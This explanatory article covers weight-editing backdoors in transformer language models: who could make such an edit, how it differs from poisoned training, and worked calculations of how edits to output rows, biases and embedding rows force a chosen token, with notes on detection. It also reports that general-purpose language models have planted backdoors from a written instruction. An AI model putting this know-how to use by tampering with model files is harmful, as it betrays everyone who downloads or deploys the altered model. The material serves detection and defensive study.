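# Weight-editing backdoors in pretrained language models and how they are detected

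## How a language model picks its next token, and what a weight edit can change

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all of its behaviour comes from its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set by training. The developer stores them in ordinary files, and anyone who can write to those files can change some of the numbers directly, without training anything. The model will still load and run. A weight-editing backdoor is such a change, made so that the model writes what the editor wants, usually only when some particular input appears. Changing a few rows of one matrix may be enough to make the model pick a chosen token at almost every step.

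### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer's computation as a series of additions to one running vector, which is also the easiest way to see where an edit takes hold. For each new token the model goes through these steps:

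1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries long.
2. For each token the model looks up an embedding row, a list of $d$ numbers in a matrix that has one row per vocabulary entry. This is the starting value of the running vector.
3. The vector passes through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Both compute an update and add it to what is already there.
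4. After the last block, a final normalisation rescales the vector. The result is the hidden state, $h$.
5. The output projection, a second matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, turns $h$ into one score per token. These scores are the logits.
6. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
7. A decoding rule picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The program appends it to the text and starts again.

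In step 4, the older form of normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. RMSNorm, used in models such as Llama 2, skips the subtraction. Both give the vector a fixed length, $\sqrt{d}$, before the model multiplies each entry by a learned gain (and, in LayerNorm, adds a learned offset). A block therefore can't give a token the highest score just by making the running vector longer; it has to change the vector's direction.

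Steps 5 and 6 take two formulas. Write $w_t$ for the output row of token $t$. Its logit is

$$z_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t$$

where the dot means: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. The score is large when the row is long and points the same way as $h$. The last term, $b_t$, is a bias, a fixed bonus for token $t$ that does not depend on the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the formula with the bias included, but many models have none, and for those $z_t = w_t \cdot h$ is the whole of it. The probability of token $t$ is then

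$$p_t = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

with the sum running over the entire vocabulary.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 100 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, $\exp(z_t - z_s)$, depends only on the difference between their logits. Adding 6 to the third logit alone raises that token's probability from 1.6% to 86.7%. The quantity to watch is therefore the logit gap, which is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

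An unedited model has mostly determined its next token by the time $h$ reaches the output projection. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured this in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Using trained probes, they found that the token eventually chosen was already the leading candidate at about 20% of positions in the first layer. Over roughly the last fifth of the layers, strong updates aligned that token's representation with its output row. An edit to an output row takes effect after all these layers, so the edited row's token can outscore a good answer that the blocks have already computed.

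### What an edit can reach

Everything the model knows about the text gets to the choice of token through $h$, and everything specific to one candidate token enters through $w_t$ and $b_t$. That leaves only a few places for an edit to sit, and they differ in how far its effects spread:

- A change to one output row alters that token's logit at every position of every text, and leaves all other logits alone. How much it alters the logit depends on $h$, so the effect varies from context to context.
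- A change to a bias adds the same amount everywhere.
- A change to an embedding row does nothing until that token turns up in the text. From then on it can affect that position and, through attention, every later one.
- A change inside the blocks alters $h$ itself, and with it potentially every logit. Such an edit can respond to a pattern in the text as well as to a single token.
- A change to the gains of the final normalisation acts on all tokens and all positions at once, which makes it a blunt instrument for favouring one token.

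An edited output row also changes the later hidden states in a generated text, but only because it changes the tokens that the model generates and then takes as input.

The list also assumes that the embedding and output projection are separate matrices, but models often have tied weights, meaning that one matrix serves both purposes. This practice goes back to work on older recurrent networks in 2017. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, say the main reason for it is to reduce model size. They report that the two matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small open model, and about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. In a tied model, a token's embedding row and output row are the same numbers, so an edit meant to make the model output a token more often also changes how it processes that token as input.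 In an untied model, the two rows can change independently, so both need checking.

Whether a model ties its weights depends partly on its size. The Qwen3 models tie them at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and untie them from 8 billion up. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as untied. A tied matrix resembles an untied output matrix more than an untied embedding matrix. When Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, the tied rows had a mean cosine similarity, after linear alignment, of 0.72 with the untied output rows and 0.53 with the untied embedding rows. Other models' output projections are therefore probably the better reference for what a normal row looks like in a tied model.

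### Backdoors, triggers and always-on edits

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) defines a backdoor attack as one that embeds hidden malicious behaviour in a model while preserving its normal behaviour on benign inputs. The trigger is the feature of the input that activates the hidden behaviour. It is often a rare word, but the attack in *MetaBackdoor* is triggered by the length of the input. In research on classifiers, the label that the attacker wants is called the target class. The equivalent for a model that writes text is the target token, which the edit is meant to make the model write.

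An edit that has little effect until its trigger appears is a triggered edit. An always-on edit favours the target token in every context.

Attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, cannot distinguish an edit that depends on the trigger from one that is always on. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) therefore also measured how often an edited model picked the target class without the trigger. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, sorted news articles into four categories. The trigger was the word "flag" at the end of the article, and the target class was Sports. The edit raised the share of triggered non-sports articles labelled Sports from 1.64% to 100%. Without the trigger, the share rose only from 1.45% to 1.55%, whereas a strong always-on edit would have raised it to near 100% as well.

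An always-on edit is not a backdoor by the strict definition, because it has no trigger and does not preserve normal behaviour. It is still tampering, since someone has altered the files so that the model writes what they chose. It is practical to treat always-on and triggered edits together because they require the same access, can sit in the same matrices, and show up in the same comparison of files. The always-on edit is also simpler to calculate. A user who sees one token over and over may well blame a bad download or a faulty conversion, so a checker has to be able to tell an edit from an accident.

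### Who could make the edit, and what the checker has

Sending prompts to a model does not change its weights, so the attacker needs write access to the files. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has this access at some point before the model is distributed or deployed. The attacker could be an insider with access to the storage where a finished model waits for release, or an uploader who downloads an open model, modifies it and publishes the result. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) suggested in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that an uploader could disguise the modified model as a mirror of a standard model or as a version specialised for some field.

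The uploader can hide among many others. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 395,000 open-weight text-generation checkpoints in August 2026, according to *The Tokens Remember* (2026). In May 2026, a malicious repository posing as an official OpenAI release reached first place on the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads, which the attackers may have inflated, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads in total.

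As far as the reports show, neither case involved edited weights. The fake OpenAI release carried its malware in a loader script, and the main campaign that Düzgün found used chat templates and extra bytes at the end of the model file. These incidents are good evidence that people publish malicious models and that others download them, but they don't show that weight-edited models are in circulation. A malware scan would be of little help against weight-edited models, because an edited weight is a number stored where the model's weights normally are, with no code attached.

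The checker starts with the model's weights, configuration and tokenizer, which are enough to read every row of every matrix and to run the model. Ideally, the checker also has a reference checkpoint, a trusted copy of the model from which the suspect one is said to derive. This copy should come from the original developer, because one from the uploader can't be trusted. With a reference, the checker can compute the weight difference for each matrix without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) writes this difference as $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$.

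The checker does not know the trigger and generally cannot hope to guess it, because a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token triggers. A model with a triggered edit can pass any number of ordinary test prompts, which is the main argument for examining the weights as well as the behaviour.

### How direct editing differs from poisoned training data

The more familiar way to plant a backdoor is through training. The attacker prepares examples that pair the trigger with the wanted output, and a model trained on them learns to produce that output when the trigger appears. The attacker can do this without touching the model's files, by getting the examples into somebody else's training set. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a test by the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear, who needed ten poisoned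 examples, about an hour and less than $100 to get an open model to write exploitable code reliably.

Direct editing requires access to the model's files but no poisoned dataset or training run. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a Qwen model with roughly 494 million weights, it also changed far fewer weights than poisoned fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the attacker's examples. Fine-tuning changed 99.8% of the weights in one version and 96.7% in another. Three direct edits with the same 100% attack success rate changed between 0.02% and 0.11%, or about 119,000 to 565,000 weights.

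Harmless fine-tuning can change nearly all of a model's weights, just as poisoning can. Full training on clean news articles changed more than 99.99% of them. Finding that nearly all the weights changed therefore doesn't show whether a model was poisoned. A change confined to a small part of the model is more informative if the uploader describes the model as fully fine-tuned, because full fine-tuning normally changes far more of the weights.

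### A short history

The first backdoors in neural networks, in 2017, targeted image classifiers. Work leading to weight edits in language models began in 2020, when Kurita and colleagues replaced the embeddings of rare trigger words as one step in poisoning a pretrained model. In 2021 a method called EP changed only the trigger word's embedding, according to Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. In 2024 BadEdit planted backdoors in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J by adapting model editing, a family of techniques for rewriting single facts in a trained model. MEGen followed in 2025 with chat models of about 7 billion parameters. In all of this work, people chose where to edit the weights and by what rule. On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of MIT and collaborators published a post, covered in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's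 brains*, in which GPT-6 Astra read and rewrote the weights of other networks directly. They named this weight-space programming. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, reports its best-known result: an edit to 0.016% of a small Qwen model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. By the end of that month, Wang and colleagues and, separately, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, had shown that general-purpose language models can plant backdoors in this way from a written instruction. Models' ability to edit weights is still uneven. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) had five models try to repair faults in language models by editing weights, and none came close to matching a repair fitted by ordinary training.

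## Calculating how an edit to the output projection raises one token

An edit to one output row changes only that token's logit, so we can calculate its effect from $z_t = w_t \cdot h + b_t$ and softmax. The formulas and worked numbers in this section are calculations, and only results attributed to a named model and source are measurements.

### A four-token example

A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens, hidden states of three numbers and no biases. Its hidden state is $A = (4, 2, 0)$ at the end of a text about cats and $B = (4, 0, 2)$ at the end of a text about dogs. The model almost never outputs the token X.

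| Token | Output row | Logit in A | Probability in A | Logit in B | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 2, 0) | 8 | 72.1% | 4 | 1.3% |
| dog | (1, 0, 2) | 4 | 1.3% | 8 | 72.1% |
| the | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 7 | 26.5% | 7 | 26.5% |
| X | (−0.5, 0, 0) | −2 | 0.003% | −2 | 0.003% |

Both hidden states have a 4 in the first coordinate, and only the other two coordinates depend on the subject of the text. The row for "the" has the largest first coordinate, which is why "the" comes a close second in both contexts. If the hidden state were just the shared part, $(4, 0, 0)$, "the" would have the highest logit, at 6, compared with 4 for "cat" and "dog". The first coordinate of a row is therefore roughly a score for how common the token is.

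### Scaling a row, adding to it, and adding a bias

Scaling multiplies every number in the row by a factor $c$. Without a bias, the logit becomes $c z$, so a factor above 1 raises a positive logit and lowers a negative one. Scaling X by 5 lowers its logit from −2 to −10 in both contexts. Scaling "the" by 1.5 raises its logit from 7 to 10.5, the highest in both contexts. Scaling also widens the gap between a token's logits in different contexts. Scaling "cat" by 1.5 raises its logit to 12 in context A but only to 6 in B, where "dog" is still higher at 8.

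Adding a vector $u$ to the row gives

$$(w_t + u) \cdot h = w_t \cdot h + u \cdot h$$

and the logit rises by $\Delta = u \cdot h$. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of X, so that $u = (3, 0, 0)$, raises its logit by $3 \times 4 = 12$ in both contexts, from −2 to 10. X now beats "cat" in A and "dog" in B. Adding 6 to the second coordinate instead would give the same rise of 12 in A and none at all in B. The direction of the added vector decides where the edit works, and its length decides how strongly.

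Any change to a row $w_t$ can be written as adding a vector $u$ to it. Scaling the row by $c$, for example, adds $u = (c-1)w_t$. A checker who has the difference between the edited and original rows can therefore calculate the change in the token's logit at hidden state $h$, $\Delta = u \cdot h$, without knowing how the editor chose the new row.

Adding $\beta$ to a token's output bias raises its logit by $\beta$ in every context, and X would need a $\beta$ of more than 10. Trained biases can be far smaller. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) found average biases of −0.13 and 0.02 for two groups of words in a small language model. If a model's design has no output bias, the attacker would have to add a bias vector to the model files, and the loading code would have to use it.

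### How large the rise has to be

The target's deficit is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's own logit. The edit doesn't change the other tokens' logits, so the target ends up with the highest logit exactly when $\Delta$ exceeds the deficit. X has a deficit of 10 in both contexts and gains 12, so its logit ends up 2 above the next highest.

The output projection affects token probabilities only through the differences between its rows. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the logit difference between two tokens as $(w_A - w_B) \cdot h$, so anything common to both rows cancels. Adding $(3, 0, 0)$ to all four rows of the toy model, for example, would change no probability. A checker who finds that every row of a real model's output projection has changed should therefore subtract the average change before calculating the effect on one token.

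To get the new probability, let $S$ be the sum of $\exp(z_j)$ over all the other tokens. Before the edit the target has $p = e^{z}/(e^{z} + S)$. The edit replaces $z$ with $z + \Delta$ and doesn't touch $S$, so

$$p' = \frac{e^{z+\Delta}}{e^{z+\Delta} + S} = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

where the last step divides top and bottom by $e^{z} + S$. For X, $p = 0.0000328$ and $\Delta = 12$ give $p' = 0.84$. Put another way, the edit multiplies the target's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\Delta}$.

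| Rise $\Delta$ | Starting from $p$ = 0.00000001 | Starting from $p$ = 0.00001 | Starting from $p$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.0015 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.00022 | 0.18 | 0.957 |
| 12 | 0.0016 | 0.62 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.032 | 0.97 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.9998 | 0.999998 |

The token's probability rises abruptly as its logit increases. If the probability starts at 0.00001, adding 5 to the logit leaves the token very unlikely, adding about 11.5 brings the probability to one half, and adding 15 makes the token nearly certain. This happens because a softmax probability is an S-shaped function of the token's own logit minus a threshold set by all the other logits, an identity that *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) uses for another purpose. Far below the threshold, adding several points to the logit barely changes the probability.

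An edit can make the target the most probable token without giving it most of the probability. The target ranks first when $p\,e^{\Delta}$ exceeds the highest probability that any other token had before the edit. With $p = 0.00001$ and $\Delta = 10$, that product is 0.22, so the target ranks first wherever no other token had more than 22%, even though its own new probability is only 0.18. A decoder that always takes the top token would write the target at every such step. One that samples at random would write it about 18% of the time, and settings such as temperature and truncation change that rate.

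An unbroken run of the target token requires a higher probability at each step. If the probability stayed at 0.97, 100 random draws would all be the target about 5% of the time. At 0.9998, this would happen 98% of the time.

### Why one added vector can work in nearly every context

An always-on edit needs $u \cdot h$ to be large for almost every hidden state the model produces. Let $m$ be the average hidden state over many texts and write each one as $h = m + e$, where $e$ is what is particular to the context. Then

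$$\Delta = u \cdot m + u \cdot e$$

The first term is the same in every context. If hidden states had no shared component, $m$ would be close to zero and no single vector could raise a token in all contexts. In the toy model, $m = (4, 1, 1)$, and $u = (3, 0, 0)$ gives a first term of 12 and a second term of zero in both contexts.

Real models have such a common part, and it is related to how often tokens occur. *Kronecker Embeddings* traces this observation to Mu and Viswanath, who found in 2018 that trained word embeddings share a dominant mean direction and a few leading components that encode frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar pattern in text-generating models, and Ethayarajh extended the finding to the hidden states of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Much of this early work treated the pattern as a defect to correct.

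The final normalisation can add a component shared by all hidden states. In GPT-2, LayerNorm's learned offset is the same at every position, so it adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, equal to the dot product of the token's output row and the offset. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 small this amount has a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency.

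They then removed the offset and measured the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies of its training text. Before the removal, the divergence was 0.14 in all four sizes of GPT-2. Afterward it was 0.83 in the small model, 0.34 in the medium one and only 0.17 in the two largest, so the offset mattered less in the bigger models. Models that end in RMSNorm generally have no offset, which means a common direction in those models has to come from the hidden states themselves.

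A more general argument comes from Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*. In any one context the log-probability of a token is its logit minus a term that all tokens share. Averaging over many contexts gives

$$\overline{\log p_t} = w_t \cdot m - C$$

with the same $C$ for every token. Up to here the result is exact for a model without biases. Cho and colleagues then replace the average of the logarithm with the logarithm of the average probability, and treat $C$ as independent of any single row. Both steps are reasonable when the logits lie close together and the vocabulary is large. The conclusion is that a token's average probability depends on how far its output row extends along the average hidden state.

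When fitted to real models, this relation explained 89% of the variation in log average probability in GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, 88% in GPT-J and 86% in Pythia 2.8B. In the toy model, the approximation ranks the tokens wrongly. "The" has the highest average log-probability, −1.33 against −2.33 for "cat" and "dog", as $w_t \cdot m$ predicts (7 against 6 and 6). But its average probability is only 26.5%, against 36.7% each for "cat" and "dog", because each of those is very likely in one context and very unlikely in the other. The second step becomes less accurate as a model's predictions become more confident.

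#### The steering experiment

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects token probabilities or is only correlated with them. In GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they estimated the direction from 8,192 Wikipedia samples, picked ten tokens at random, and shifted each token's output row along the direction, aiming to multiply or divide its average probability by factors of up to 20.

On other Wikipedia samples, the average miss was a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.8 in GPT-2 XL and 1.3 in GPT-J. Without an edit, it would have been a factor of 3, and editing GPT-2 along a random direction did slightly worse. The probabilities of the other tokens hardly changed relative to one another. After editing, GPT-2 scored 0.96 and GPT-2 XL scored 0.91 on a measure of similarity for generated text, where 1 means no difference. Cho and colleagues did not run that test on GPT-J because of the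 cost.

This is good evidence that a small change to one row along a common direction does what the formula predicts. Multiplying a rare token's probability by 20 takes a logit rise of only $\ln 20$, about 3, while taking a token from 0.00001 to 0.97 takes a rise of 15, which multiplies its odds by more than three million. The formula $\Delta = u \cdot h$ is exact as long as the hidden states stay the same, so it also holds for larger edits, but Cho and colleagues' measurements don't show this. Their figures are also averages over many texts and don't show how evenly the rise was spread across contexts.

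#### Later work

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for the frequency direction in 14 much larger and newer models, with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Using only the output projection and token counts from a large public corpus, they searched for the single direction along which the output rows best reproduce the logarithms of those counts. It explained 86–92% of the variation in log counts for Llama models, 77–83% for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, and 75–81% for Pythia. Pythia's published training checkpoints show that the direction was absent at the start and appeared within a few thousand steps.

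The output rows encode frequency in both current and older models, but hidden states don't always point in the frequency direction, which makes a simple edit less reliable. Liu, Arora and colleagues measured each hidden state's loading, $\lambda$, on that direction. At $\lambda = 1$, corpus frequency has its full weight in the prediction. At 0 it has none, and a negative loading penalizes common tokens. The loading is high at the beginning of a passage, falls as the context becomes more informative, and jumps up again if the text abruptly changes topic.

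Late in a passage, the average loading was 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B, 0.44 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.17 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Llama 3.1 70B. It stayed above 0.9 in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models. Twelve of 13 variants with extra training for reasoning or mathematics had lower loadings than their base models.

The rise in the target's logit from adding a vector along the frequency direction is proportional to $\lambda$, so an edit's strength can be calculated from these measurements. In Llama 3.2 3B, 299 tokens into a passage, $\lambda$ averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.20 across passages. If an edit along this direction raises the target's logit by 15 on average at that position, the rise is 8.5 in a passage where $\lambda$ is one standard deviation below the mean. At two standard deviations below, the rise is 2, far too little to give a rare token the highest logit. In the 70B model,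 the same kind of edit would on average slightly lower the target's logit late in a passage.

That doesn't rule out always-on edits in large models, because the frequency direction and the average hidden state need not coincide. They coincide only as far as Cho and colleagues' approximation holds, and it is weakest in confident models. The better question for a given model is how much its hidden states have in common in any direction, and three further sets of measurements bear on that:

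- *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the average vector for each token with the average over all tokens. At GPT-2's last layer the typical distance between them is 0.3 times the length of the overall average. In Gemma-2's deeper layers it is 0.6–0.7 times. Single hidden states scatter more widely than these per-token averages.
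- *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity between the last hidden states of different prompts. It is around 0.8 in a Pythia model and around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, at all layers except the last, which the comparison excludes.
- Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, multiplied text embeddings, which are vectors pooled from the final layer's outputs, by the output projection. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the top-scoring tokens were mostly frequent words that had little to do with the text.

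For a large set of vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is the square of their average cosine with the common direction. A pairwise figure of 0.8 therefore means an average cosine of about 0.89 with the common direction, and 0.2 means about 0.45. If the last layer resembles the others and the hidden states have equal length, the best common vector for a Llama or Mistral model has to be roughly twice as long as the one for Pythia to produce the same average rise. Its effect will also vary more between contexts. The toy states $A$ and $B$ have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, so the toy model resembles Pythia and makes the edit look easier than it would be in Llama.

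### What the final normalisation allows

The final normalisation limits how long $h$ can be, and so limits what an edit of a given size can do. Demeter and colleagues write the logit, apart from the bias, as the length of the row times the length of $h$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The same holds for the rise:

$$\Delta = \lVert u \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta \le \lVert u \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert$$

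Since the normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gains apply, $\lVert h \rVert$ can't exceed $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest gain. LayerNorm's offset can add at most its own length to $\lVert h \rVert$. In the toy model, both hidden states have length 4.47, so a vector of length 3 could raise a logit by at most 13.4. The vector $(3, 0, 0)$ raises it by 12.

For a model with $d = 4096$ and all gains equal to 1, $h$ has length 64, so a rise of 15 requires an added vector of length at least 0.23. If the cosine between the added vector and $h$ averages 0.45, the length must be 0.52 for the rise to average 15. Spread evenly over the row, this changes each of the 4,096 numbers by about 0.008. A checker therefore can't expect any single number to look strange and has to measure the row as a whole, for example by checking for an unusual length, which is itself a detection signal.

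The gains in real models are not all 1, and model files store them in different ways. Gemma 2 multiplies by one plus the stored value, according to *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025). Treating the stored values as the gains will therefore give the wrong length for $h$.

In models that end in LayerNorm, part of an added vector may also have no effect that depends on the context. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes one direction from the hidden state, so changing a row along that direction (adjusted for the gains) can add only a constant to the token's logit, through LayerNorm's offset. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) removes this component from the output projection before analysing it. The paper lists Pythia as ending in LayerNorm, and Llama and Qwen as ending in RMSNorm.

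### Models that cap their logits

Some models pass the logits through one more function before softmax. The Gemma Team's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives it as

$$z_{\text{capped}} = 30 \tanh(z / 30)$$

for the final layer. The function leaves small logits almost unchanged and bends large ones so that none can go beyond 30 or −30. The practice has continued: He and colleagues left two Gemma-4 models out of one of their comparisons because these still apply such a cap.

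The cap preserves the order of the logits, so the condition for a token to have the highest logit stays the same, unless two capped values are so close to 30 that rounding makes them equal. However, the cap shrinks the gap between logits. If the toy model had Gemma 2's cap, the edited X would have a logit of 9.65 instead of 10, "cat" would have 7.82 instead of 8, and the probability of X would fall from 0.84 to 0.82.

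Capping shrinks the differences between logits much more when the logits are higher. Raw logits of 37 and 25 differ by 12, but after capping they differ by 4.8. If a rival token's capped logit is 25, no edit can raise the target's capped logit more than 5 above it, which limits the target's probability to about 99.3% even with no other competitors. The formula for $p'$ still works for a capped model if $\Delta$ is the change in the capped logit. To find $\Delta$, a checker should calculate the raw logits before and after the edit and pass both through the cap.

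The cap's bend matters at logits that Gemma-2 produces. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests a geometric formula, based on a linear approximation, for the largest effect that changing a hidden state can have on the output. The prediction was off by a median of 2.1–5.6% in models without a cap, depending on the model, and by 28% in Gemma-2. Recomputing Gemma-2's results without the cap removed most, but not all, of the difference between it and the other models.

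### Tokens that cannot win

Some tokens can't get the highest logit from any hidden state because of where their output rows lie. Suppose the toy vocabulary had a fifth token, "pet", with the row $(1, 1, 1)$. This row is halfway between the rows for "cat" and "dog", so the logit of "pet" is always the average of their logits and can't be greater than both. More generally, a token can never have the highest logit if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Such a row is a weighted average of rows on the hull's surface, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits.

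Demeter and colleagues proved this for models without biases and called the effect stolen probability. They then tested for affected words in two kinds of small recurrent language model, with output rows of 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. In one of them, AWD-LSTM, their approximate test placed 6,155 words inside the hull at 50 dimensions and 2,064 at 200. At 200 dimensions, the highest probability the model gave each word on its training text averaged 0.1% for the 500 most favoured interior words, compared with 99% for words outside the hull. The same figure for interior words was 40% in the other model, a mixture of softmaxes, so the severity of the effect depended heavily on the architecture.

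Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replied with an exact test that also handles biases. For each token, it checks whether any hidden state with entries between −100 and 100 gives that token the highest score. Every token passed in seven language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that failed, nearly all of them rare fragments and stray characters. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) describes running Grivas et al.'s code on two more language models, where every token also passed.

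The reply is convincing for transformers used as language models. The effect had already weakened as Demeter and colleagues added dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expected a random output layer of 10,000 tokens to have no such rows beyond about 30 dimensions, and current models have thousands. However, a token that could win for some hidden state may still never win in practice. In the toy model, X could win if the first coordinate of $h$ were strongly negative, but the model never produces such a state.

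Being inside the hull does not protect a row from an edit, because adding a long enough vector moves the row out. Adding $(3, 0, 0)$ to the row for "pet" gives it a logit of 18 in both contexts. An edit to one row can also stop a different token from ever having the highest logit. Before the edit to X, "the" had the highest logit whenever the hidden state contained little besides the shared part. After the edit, a quarter of the row for "cat", a quarter of the row for "dog" and half of the new row for X add up to $(1.75, 0.5, 0.5)$, which is the row for "the" plus 0.25 in the first coordinate. For every hidden state with a positive first coordinate, at least one of those three tokens therefore has a higher logit than "the", even in contexts where X does not have the highest logit.

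## Calculating what an edit to the embedding weights adds

Unlike an output-row edit, an edit to an embedding row has an effect only when the row's token is in the model's input. The model may have just generated the token, in which case the edit affects the prediction of the next one, or the token may already have been in the user's text, where it can act as a trigger. The effect has a simple formula in the first case, under a few assumptions, but not in the second, where most of what is known comes from experiments.

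### Feedback from a token the model has just written

Suppose a model with tied weights has just written token X, whose row is $e$. At the next step the running vector starts at $e$, the blocks add their updates, and the final normalisation rescales the sum. Write $r$ for everything the blocks add. With RMSNorm and all gains equal to 1,

$$h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{e + r}{\lVert e + r \rVert}$$

Because the weights are tied, $e$ is also X's output row, so X's logit is

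$$z_X = e \cdot h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\lVert e \rVert^2 + e \cdot r}{\lVert e + r \rVert}$$

If $e$ is much longer than $r$, the hidden state is close to $\sqrt{d}\,e/\lVert e \rVert$ and X's logit is close to $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert e \rVert$. The logit of another token $s$, with row $w_s$, is about $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_s \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w_s$ and $e$. If $e$ is the longest row in the matrix, no other token can have a higher logit than X, and the model outputs X again.

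This is a calculation, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The blocks add little compared with $e$. This is the assumption most likely to fail for an ordinary row. It becomes safer as $e$ gets longer, because most current models also normalise the running vector before each block. A block then receives an input of the same length however long $e$ is, so its update can't keep growing with $e$.
- The gains are equal. With unequal gains, X's logit is $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert e \rVert$ times a weighted average of the gains, and being the longest row no longer guarantees a win.
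- The model has no logit cap. Gemma 2's cap would hold X's logit below 30.
- The model uses the row as stored. Some models multiply it by a constant first, which makes $e$ longer relative to $r$ without making the output row any longer.

The table gives X's logit for a model with $d = 4096$ in which the blocks add a vector $r$ of length 10 and X's row originally had length 1. The edit only lengthens the row. In the third column, $r$ is perpendicular to $e$, and in the fourth, $r$ includes a component that exactly cancels the original row. The fourth column may be closer to a trained model, which has to avoid repeating every token it reads.

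| Length of X's row | Limit, $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert e \rVert$ | Perpendicular updates | Updates that cancel the original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 128 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 192 | 55 | 38 |
| 10 | 640 | 453 | 429 |
| 30 | 1,920 | 1,821 | 1,816 |

The limit is a poor estimate until the row is several times longer than the blocks' contribution, but an edit can start a loop well before that. With perpendicular updates, doubling a short row roughly quadruples the token's own logit, because the edit lengthens the output row and also turns the hidden state towards it. In an untied model, doubling the output row would only double the logit. Holding $r$ fixed in these calculations is a simplification, because lengthening a row changes the mixture that later blocks receive, though not the first block's normalised input.

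In the toy model from the output-row calculation, feedback makes runs of X longer. After the edit, X's row was $(2.5, 0, 0)$ and X had a probability of 84% after the text about cats. Suppose the toy model is tied, the blocks add almost nothing after X, and the hidden state has the same length as before, 4.47. The hidden state after reading X is then $(4.47, 0, 0)$, which gives X a logit of 11.2 and "the" a logit of 6.7, so X's probability rises to 98.6%. A run of X would last about 6 tokens on average if each draw had an 84% chance of being X, and about 73 if the chance were 98.6%.

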